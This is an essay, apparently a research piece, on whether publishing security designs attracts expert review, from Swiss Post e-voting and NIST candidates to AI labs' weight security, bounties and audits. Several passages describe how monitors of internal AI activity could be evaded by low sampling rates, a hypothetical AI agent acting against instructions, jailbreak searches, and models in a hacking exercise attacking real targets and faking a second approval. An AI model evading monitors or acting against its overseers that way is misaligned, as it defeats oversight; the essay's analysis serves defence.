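Before counting, the system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes while shuffling. Each server therefore has to supply a mathematical proof that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in, without revealing their new order.

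The proof relies on commitments, which Lewis compares to locked boxes. The server locks certain numbers away and later has to show that they fit its answers to unpredictable questions. The proof is worthless if the server can change a number after locking it away.

To commit to a number a, the server picks a random number r and publishes H^r × G^a, where H and G are fixed public values. Nobody should know how G and H are related. If the server knows that G = H^3, it can rewrite the published value as H^(r + 3a). For example, if a is 2 and r is 10, the published value is H^16. The server can later claim that a was 4 and r was 4, because 4 + 3 × 4 is also 16.

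Swiss Post's code generated G and H in a way that made this relationship available to the server. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published a demonstration with four votes, for options 2, 2, 3 and 7. The server changed them to 2, 3, 3 and 7, so option 3 won instead of option 2, and the proof still passed verification.

Whoever ran the server or supplied its software could have exploited this flaw. One version of the attack also required the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt the votes. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) notes that an outsider couldn't have used the flaw to break in. Haines and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had created it deliberately.

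Scytl had a formal proof that the system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound. Scytl said that code for generating the values safely already existed. As far as the researchers knew, none of the official auditors had noticed that the system wasn't using that code.

The team soon found another two serious flaws, both with the same cause. Some of the system's proofs depend on a challenge number, which the software should calculate from every part of the claim being proved. Swiss Post's software left parts out, so a cheater could finish the proof first and then choose the missing parts to fit it. Pereira already knew this type of flaw well, having co-written a paper about it in 2012. James Forshaw was likewise familiar with the type of flaw he found in TrueCrypt's Windows driver.

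One of the two flaws also affected the version the four cantons were using. Voters received a sheet of secret codes by post, and after voting they checked that the code on the screen matched the one for their choice. Malicious software on a voter's computer could submit a meaningless vote and still display the right code. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the vote of 19 May 2019 and abandoned that version in July. Some of the flaws also appeared in Scytl software that the Australian state of New South Wales was then using in an election. That code wasn't open to public review, so voters there benefited from a Swiss disclosure rule.

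### Why the government began paying for reviews

In 2019 the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which authorises e-voting, paid outside experts to examine the version already in use rather than rely on them to do it for free. It hired a security company, a group from Bern that included Haenni, and Pereira and Teague. They found further vulnerabilities.

The Federal Chancellery had lost confidence in the existing checks. Cantons or the system's operator had been commissioning the certification, and the certifiers had missed the flaws. In 2020 the Chancellery consulted outside experts, whose advice appears in its *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020). They wanted the government or an independent committee to commission the examinations, and didn't consider certification crucial. They also recommended publication without a non-disclosure agreement and a permanent bounty that covered the source code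 and documentation.

The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* explains the new rules that took effect in July 2022. The Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations. Anyone can download the code anonymously, and the rules require a bounty large enough to attract experts. The federal government expected one-off costs of about CHF 1.25 million in 2021 and 2022, with the examinations among the main expenses.

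Uncommissioned review also has limits. Haines and colleagues wrote that they had inspected only a small fraction of the code. A government that authorises each vote needs people to examine the rest by a certain date, and researchers who choose their own subjects can't promise that. Swissinfo reported that the first examinations the Chancellery commissioned under its new approach found more flaws in the cryptographic protocol.

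The bounty has attracted top experts at least once. In 2021 Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry, three salaried French researchers, received €40,000 for finding a flaw in Swiss Post's new e-voting system (LORIA, *A 40K "bug bounty" for our researchers*, 2021). Dishonest authorities could have used the flaw to learn, without being detected, how voters of their choice had voted (Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system*, 2022). The team's award was roughly a sixth of the total of about €246,000 that Swiss Post had paid out by mid-2026.

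But the same three people, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, also attacked CHVote, the rival system that the canton of Geneva had developed and then stopped running in 2019. *Breaking verifiability and vote privacy in CHVote* describes nine attacks or variants. Since Geneva no longer ran the system, it is unlikely that anyone offered them a bounty for this work. They might well have examined Swiss Post's system without a bounty too.

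None of the 103 reports that bounty hunters submitted between July and September 2025 concerned the cryptographic protocol of Swiss Post's e-voting system, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). Swiss Post had rejected 84 of the 89 reports it had assessed and rated the other five as low severity. The annual attack test in July 2026 produced 85 reports, six of which were confirmed. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) reports that one was of high severity because it could have made the voting server unavailable. The lack of reports about the protocol may mean that it has few flaws left, or that few cryptographers are still examining it. The Chancellery has kept paying experts to examine new releases.

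### Breaking the candidates for a new standard

NIST, the US standards agency, has attracted far more free review than Swiss Post. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit designs that could withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions, published them in December 2017 and asked everyone to try to break them. NIST paid no prizes, but attackers broke several of the designs within weeks.

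Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, lasted much longer. Its public key is a set of equations that are hard to solve unless you know a hidden structure. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the idea in 2005, and by 2020 Rainbow was one of NIST's seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, found a much faster way to uncover the structure. His attack, described in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, took 53 hours on average against the smallest version that Rainbow's designers had proposed. NIST didn't select Rainbow.

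Beullens had also helped design LUOV, another signature scheme in the same competition, and a team that included Ding had broken some versions of LUOV in 2019. Competitors have a reason to read each other's designs closely, and they already have the skills to do it. A company that publishes a design outside a competition doesn't get this scrutiny from rival entrants.

SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was based on a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST had kept SIKE in the competition for another round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core. They used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which nobody had connected to SIKE despite years of study by specialists.

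Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version, and the new attack broke it within minutes. The prize may have encouraged people to try, but Castryck had worked on related mathematics for years before Microsoft announced it, and Beullens had no prize to aim for.

### Finding flaws before a protocol is final

Academics can do more good if they examine a design before anyone relies on it. The engineers who developed TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, published their drafts and encouraged researchers to analyse them before the final version came out in August 2018.

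Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe, from Oxford and Royal Holloway, modelled a draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, a program that searches protocols for attacks. They found that an attacker could impersonate a user if the developers added a proposed feature for identifying users later in a connection. The developers changed the design more than two years before it became final, so no user had to install a fix. The researchers got a publication, and there was no prize.

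Even so, they and the other academics who analysed TLS 1.3 missed an attack. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron, who worked at the University of Haifa and Amazon, showed that an attacker could sometimes trick a computer that shared a secret key with a partner into connecting to itself. Earlier proofs hadn't covered that situation, much as Scytl's proof hadn't covered the choice of G and H.

### What attracted the experts

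| Flaw | Who employed the finders | Reward | What they could test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post, shuffle | Two universities and a non-profit | CHF 5,000, not promised beforehand | Code and specification | 33 days |
| Swiss Post, vote secrecy | French research institutes | €40,000 bounty | Code and protocol | Under nine months |
| Rainbow | IBM | None | Mathematical design and code | 17 years (4 in the competition) |
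| SIKE | A university | $50,000 prize for a weakened version | Mathematical design and code | 11 years (under 5 in the competition) |
| TLS 1.3, impersonation | Two universities | None | Draft specification | Found before the final version |

Nearly all of these designs came with a claim precise enough for one counterexample to disprove. Swiss Post's system was supposed to make it practically impossible to produce a passing proof for altered votes, so a demonstration that altered a single vote and still produced a passing proof refuted the claim. The designers of Rainbow and SIKE claimed that finding a key would take an impossible amount of computing. OpenSSL's developers had made no comparable claim about the heartbeat feature.

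The reviewers could also test their ideas on their own computers, without anyone's help. Beullens needed only a laptop, and Lewis's team could run Swiss Post's own code to confirm that their false proof passed. Reviewers could then publish the results as research, which many people would notice because national elections and future encryption standards are important.

Permission to report findings also mattered. Swiss Post nearly lost its best reviewers by asking them to sign an agreement, and they might never have seen the code if someone hadn't posted an unofficial copy. Widespread public criticism of the terms led the Chancellery to tell Swiss Post to revise them.

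Timing probably helped too. NIST cut the field from 69 designs to 26 and then to 15, so experts could concentrate on fewer designs each time. The developers of TLS 1.3 asked for analysis while they could still change the protocol. Players in Diekmann's game don't know whether anyone else will act, but experts with a public deadline at least know when their work will be most useful.

However, someone found a flaw in each of these cases, so they can't show how often experts ignore a design that meets the same conditions.

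### Published designs that few people checked

After breaking Swiss Post's shuffle, Haines and colleagues checked how other published voting software chose the equivalents of G and H. They found the same weakness in one part of UniCrypt, a Swiss library, and in prototypes from two other projects. These projects' claims were as precise as Swiss Post's, and anyone could have tested them. But UniCrypt's developers said the weak part was a student project, and as far as the researchers knew, no real election had used it. With so little at stake, cryptographers had little reason to check it, although changing about three lines in a typical system built on UniCrypt would have switched it to the insecure version.

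CHVote is a less clear case. In 2016 Geneva published parts of an earlier version, which had been used in real elections, and in 2019 it published the unfinished new version. Haines and colleagues checked how the new version chose its public values and found no mistake. Cortier and colleagues later found their nine attacks in other parts of the design. So at least one expert team had examined CHVote for free, but only for the type of flaw it was already studying.

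TrueCrypt is the best counterexample. It met most of the same conditions, and the team that found its keyfile flaw was free to publish the result. Yet after TrueCrypt had been public for nine years, nobody was known to have fully analysed its cryptography, and donors eventually paid for an audit.

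## Would an AI lab's published security design draw expert reviewers?

An AI lab's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the lab's monitoring or its filters against misuse. A lab's security design therefore mostly describes who can reach the weights and what would stop a thief from copying them. Unlike the design of a voting protocol or a disk-encryption program, it covers staff, buildings and suppliers as well as software.

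### What labs have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a fairly detailed public example of a security design. ASL-3 is the company's name for its protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic listed the people it meant to stop from stealing model weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It excluded government hackers who target the company specifically, and "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It also considered six routes an attacker might take: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins, cloud servers, gradually expanding limited access, and copying data to the outside.

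Anthropic had added more than 100 controls and described a few of them. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get short-term approval from a second person. Employees' devices run only approved programs. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 10 megabits a second without setting off an alarm, copying the weights would take more than 18 days, during which the security staff might notice other signs of the theft. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary.

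Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports about its models. In the February 2026 edition, it described ten weight-security controls in a sentence or two each and marked a redaction in one of them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on rud.is, the August edition also lists ten controls, but Anthropic removed caveats about six without saying which. In a public roadmap of its safety goals, Anthropic (2026) said it redacts information partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

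The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also cover the security of model weights. OpenAI's lists general kinds of control, such as access management, and DeepMind's mainly matches dangerous capabilities to target security levels. None of these documents is detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the system and attack it.

### What the law requires

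California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A duty to describe outside assessment is weaker than a duty to hire someone to review the lab's security. Developers may also redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

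The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though labs can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks where needed to deal with systemic risks, and lets them leave out details if publishing them would weaken security. A lab can therefore satisfy both sets of publication rules with a document that gives a security expert very little to examine.

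### Six premises

Suppose that a lab goes further and publishes its whole security design. The hope that unpaid experts will make the lab safer depends on six premises:

1. Outsiders can check the design as well as read it.
2. Qualified people have time to do this.
3. They gain something from it.
4. They can test the lab's claims and report flaws safely.
5. The lab acts on their reports.
6. The review helps the lab more than publication helps attackers.

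### Checking a document

When Lewis and her colleagues doubted Swiss Post's shuffle, they ran its code and produced a false proof that passed. Reviewers can't test a design document this way. Suppose a lab's design requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights. A careful reader may notice that nothing in it stops a manager from opening a second account and approving her own request. If the lab also published its access software, the reader could install it and test whether that works. But even then, only someone with access to the lab's real systems could find out that an engineer had switched off the check on one server during an outage and forgotten to switch it back on.

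Real labs do have such gaps. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic named "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. A more serious gap affected the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, the filters didn't run on traffic from roughly 50,000 contractors who give feedback on the models. Nobody could have discovered this gap by reading about how the filters worked. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of suspicious exchanges, according to rud.is. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

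Readers can also notice where a lab's practice may conflict with its promises. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams, yet ran the models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive ordered it to, because it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

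Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud data centres too, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. His colleague Holden Karnofsky thought Habryka's scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka answered that hardly anyone would count another company's executives as insiders. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that on Karnofsky's reading it covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

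This was a real review of a security design, apparently unpaid, and it exposed an important ambiguity in what the lab had promised, but it couldn't establish whether the weights were safe. The best technical evidence in the discussion came from a commissioned audit, cited by a commenter. NCC Group had examined the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers and found no gap that would let Amazon's staff reach customers' data. Habryka still doubted that the hardware would withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access, and neither Habryka nor the commenter could test it.

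### Apple's copy of its own system

Apple has shown how a company can let outsiders test its security design. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can see the user's data. With *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released a detailed security guide, some of the source code, and a research environment in which people can run the server software on their own computers.

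The privacy promise depends on a check called remote attestation. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software and signs the result. The phone encrypts the user's request for that server only if the hash matches an entry on a public list of approved software. Researchers can study the software on the list, so they know what they are attacking. The privacy promise is also precise enough for one demonstration to disprove, like the claims that attracted cryptographers to Swiss Post's system.

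Apple also offers up to $1 million for a demonstration that an attacker could run any code on its Private Cloud Compute servers with any privileges, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. CyberInsider reports that selected researchers and auditors had the material before the public did, so Apple didn't rely only on strangers to review it.

These announcements show what Apple offered reviewers, but not how many accepted or what they found. Apple's bounty terms give researchers little reason to look for flaws early. Apple may add 50 percent to the reward for a flaw in a new feature of test software, but PCC's server software has no public test versions.

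An AI lab could copy parts of this approach. For example, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. If Anthropic released the software, outsiders could try to fool it, but they still couldn't check who has keys to the building.

### Two commissioned reviews

Meta and Google built similar systems and paid auditors to examine them. Meta's version, Private Processing, lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without letting Meta read them. It uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a computer designed to keep out even the computer's owner.

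Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), several of the flaws undermined the service's promise of privacy, and Meta patched all of those.

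One high-severity issue was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness. A compromised server might be able to send a phone an old signed hash of the software it ran before the attack. Trail of Bits also warned about anything the hardware doesn't measure. If a server loads a settings file after calculating the hash, a malicious file could change what the server does without changing the hash. A medium-severity issue was that a change of encryption keys could reveal who a user was. If a server gives one person a unique key, it can recognise every request that uses it.

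Some of these flaws are in the design, so a skilled reader might have spotted them in a good enough document. Others depend on details that even a long document would probably omit. The auditors had enough access to find both kinds, and did so before anyone used the service.

Meta also hired NCC Group, whose cryptography, hardware and AI specialists spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. The service also relies on other companies, as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes. Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software, and Fastly passes on requests so that Meta doesn't see where they come from. A reviewer who examined only Meta's part would miss some of the risks.

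NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute system is the closest match to a paid review of a security design. The first phase covered the architecture, and the second covered selected components in detail (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). Google supplied documents, directed the auditors to the relevant code and answered questions in a dedicated chat. NCC Group still noted limits to its coverage of several components.

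The auditors found that someone might be able to identify users by measuring delays in the relay that hides their internet addresses. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes such measurements unreliable, as The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported. Google may be right, but outsiders couldn't easily check. Google wrote that an external auditor had validated the design for the initial release, and said it would later add ways for others to verify the system.

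The auditors' findings are public, but the value of Apple's offer depends on private reports and on searches that nobody recorded, so it would be unfair to conclude from these cases that only paid review works. The audits do show how much work it takes to review such systems. If Joan, the hospital network manager, gave five hours a week to a review the size of NCC Group's for Meta, she would need 115 × 8 / 5 = 184 weeks, or about three and a half years.

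### Who would spend the time?

Some people will read what a famous lab publishes. Anthropic's August Risk Report was 186 pages long, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through it and found that almost all of it was new information. The blogger at rud.is read it for its security content. By connecting facts from different parts, he noticed that the hacking incidents behind a higher risk rating had all happened in a kind of traffic of which Anthropic monitored only 0.2 percent. Anthropic got this useful criticism without having to commission it.

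Many more people study the models. In February Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were examining its released models in ways that might expose serious misbehaviour. It based this on rough indicators, including more than 900 LessWrong posts in a year that mentioned its model Claude, and acknowledged that such counts overstate the relevant work. But the estimate is plausible, because anyone with an account can question the model, show others the answer and write a paper about it. Experts can't experiment on a description of a two-person approval rule, so a security design probably wouldn't attract the same interest.

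A researcher who proved a flaw in a leading lab's security would become well known. One with only an unproven suspicion might get some attention online but would find it hard to publish as research. Reviewers also could not present the most alarming conclusion as new, because Anthropic has already stated that neither it nor any other leading lab can keep out the most capable government hackers.

Most experts qualified to review a lab's design already have jobs, so their employers would need a reason to pay for their time. Rival labs employ many of the best-qualified people, but these labs have little reason to help a competitor, and the competitor might not want them studying its defences.

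### Permission to test

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called for two protections for independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects those people from losing their accounts for this work. Researchers need both because someone testing whether a model will give dangerous advice has to ask for that advice, which can look like misuse and break the company's terms.

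These protections would help people who test models through ordinary accounts, but they don't solve the harder problem of testing how a lab protects its weights. To find out whether the two-person rule works on the live system, Joan would have to try to break in. The lab's staff couldn't easily tell her from a thief, and if she succeeded, she might expose the weights to real thieves. The lab's promise not to sue her wouldn't bind the cloud company that owns the computers, or a public prosecutor.

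Apple avoids most of this by letting researchers attack a copy. A lab can also hire testers and agree in advance on what they may test, as Anthropic does for simulated attacks on its own systems. Neither approach gives an uninvited reviewer permission to test the whole design.

### Would the lab listen?

Labs have some record of acting on commissioned reviews. Meta patched the flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy promise. Anthropic reported that outside audits of its first ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improving it, though it didn't publish the suggestions or show which it adopted.

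Habryka's experience was less encouraging. He sent Anthropic a version of his argument one or two months before publishing it. In the public discussion, Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy next time. But Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published about three months later, still defined sophisticated insiders as insiders with access to systems that process the weights, which leaves unclear whether a cloud company's staff count. It also still listed corporate espionage among the threats the protections cover.

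One case can't show that labs ignore free advice. However, a hired auditor has a contract, a contact person and usually a date for checking the fixes. An unpaid reviewer has only an email address to write to, and their message may arrive among hundreds of AI-written ones. The curl project struggled to triage reports even though its maintainers could run the code in question. A lab might need several departments to decide whether a complaint about its data centres is valid, and it couldn't always explain its answer without revealing more of the design.

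### What attackers would learn

Cryptographers try to build systems that stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. Publishing the design of such a system should do no harm. Some of a lab's defences come close to meeting this standard. A thief who knows about the limit of 10 megabits a second still needs 18 days to copy the weights, but also learns to stay just below the limit.

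Other defences work much less well once an attacker knows the details. Anthropic checks 25 percent of one kind of internal AI activity for dangerous behaviour and 0.2 percent of another, according to the blog rud.is. Suppose an attacker, or an AI agent acting against instructions, needs to take ten harmful actions, and the monitor picks actions at random. The chance that the monitor misses all ten is 0.75^10, or about 6 percent, in the first kind of activity, and 0.998^10, or about 98 percent, in the second. Publishing the rates helped the blogger criticise the monitoring, but it also shows an attacker which activity is checked less. Anthropic published the rates but withheld the simple ways to disable the monitoring, which seems a reasonable compromise.

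Secrecy also works better for a lab than for a program, because attackers can download a program and study it even without the source code, which they can't do with a lab. And a lab can't always fix a published weakness quickly. The maintainer of the certificate library can correct the faulty loop in a day, while a badly planned data centre may take months to change.

The case for secrecy is also limited, because thousands of current and former employees, suppliers and cloud engineers know parts of a lab's design, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe one of them. An unpaid reviewer like Joan couldn't do that and wouldn't try. Redactions therefore keep out honest reviewers more reliably than they keep out the most dangerous attackers, though they may still stop less capable thieves.

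The details that would let unpaid outside reviewers check the design are often the ones that would help an attacker most. Removing them makes publication safer but the review less useful.

### AI reviewers

AI models greatly reduce the time a review takes. Anyone can ask one to read a 186-page report, list its contradictions and compare it with the previous edition. Habryka did a little of this when he asked Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini who counted as an insider, and both answers supported his reading. Free reviews like this will probably become routine for any document a major lab publishes.

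But a model can't detect a redacted caveat or a switched-off control any better than a person can. AI reviewers do best when they can try something and observe the result, as in the scans of open code and Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safety filters. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the original target for the search was to match or outperform the hundreds of people in the company's bounty programme. Anthropic compared the system with the bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

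Anthropic judged this contest itself, and jailbreaks are not flaws in weight security. Still, the result suggests that a lab may soon need less outside help finding flaws in anything it can test automatically, and more help questioning what it chose to test.

Attackers can use the same models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using several models with internet access and some safeguards removed. In ten runs, according to rud.is, the models took action against real targets. One hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Anthropic's design lists attacks through suppliers' software as one of the six routes to its weights. The same trick with a second account could also defeat a careless two-person rule.

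AI doesn't have to help attackers and defenders equally, though. A lab can give its own model the full design, the source code and logs from the live systems, while an outside attacker's model has to work from whatever is public or stolen. Publishing the full design would reduce that advantage. Cheap AI review is therefore a better argument for private review with full access than for publishing everything and hoping volunteers will review it.

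### Choosing between four options

A lab that wants outside review has roughly four options, which it can combine:

| Option | What reviewers can check | Who pays | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only | Scope, wording and contradictions | Nobody, or the reviewers' employers | Habryka found an unclear promise but couldn't test the protections |
| Publish with a bounty | Whatever the lab lets outsiders run | The lab, for valid reports only | Apple offers up to $1 million, but the amount of review is unknown |
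| Commission an audit and publish the report | The design, code and systems within the agreed scope | The lab | Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in WhatsApp's service |
| Give vetted reviewers confidential access | Full documents and some internal systems | The lab or an outside funder | METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring |

A bounty works well for the parts of a design that people can run, but badly for the rest, because the lab would have to decide whether a theoretical flaw deserves a reward and could save money by calling it out of scope. The test for Apple's top reward is much clearer because it depends on whether the attacker's code runs on the server.

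METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried reviewing a lab's work with confidential access. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched by August. METR has also read confidential versions of Anthropic's safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions in the public version, so readers get an independent opinion on what Anthropic left out. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. These documents show that reviewers with confidential access can still disagree with a lab in public, though neither was a review of weight security.

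The main danger is that the lab chooses friendly reviewers or shows them only its best work. Anthropic has partly addressed this. It says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since April 2026, and that the Trust must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside labs, including who should fund them.

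The evidence favours paying experts to examine the full design and the live systems in confidence, then publishing a report on what they examined, what they couldn't, and whether the lab fixed the problems they found. The lab should still publish as much of the design as it safely can, because people like Habryka notice promises that a hired auditor might accept. It should also offer a bounty for any part that outsiders can run. OSTIF's audits cost about $117,000 each in 2025, and even several times that would be a small expense for a lab that trains leading models.

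The case against relying on publication alone is fairly strong. Reading could not have revealed the missing filters, and most of the premises fail or hold only in part for a redacted document. There is much less evidence for choosing between a commissioned audit and vetted reviewers paid by someone else. Labs decide which audits to publish, so the public record may make both look better than they are.

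A lab could test this by publishing a design, inviting unpaid comments for six months, and then paying two teams to review it, one with only the document and the other with access to the real systems too. If the unpaid reviewers had already reported most of what the document-only team found, that would suggest free review works better than the evidence so far indicates. The extra findings from the team with system access would show how much reviewers can't find from the document alone.
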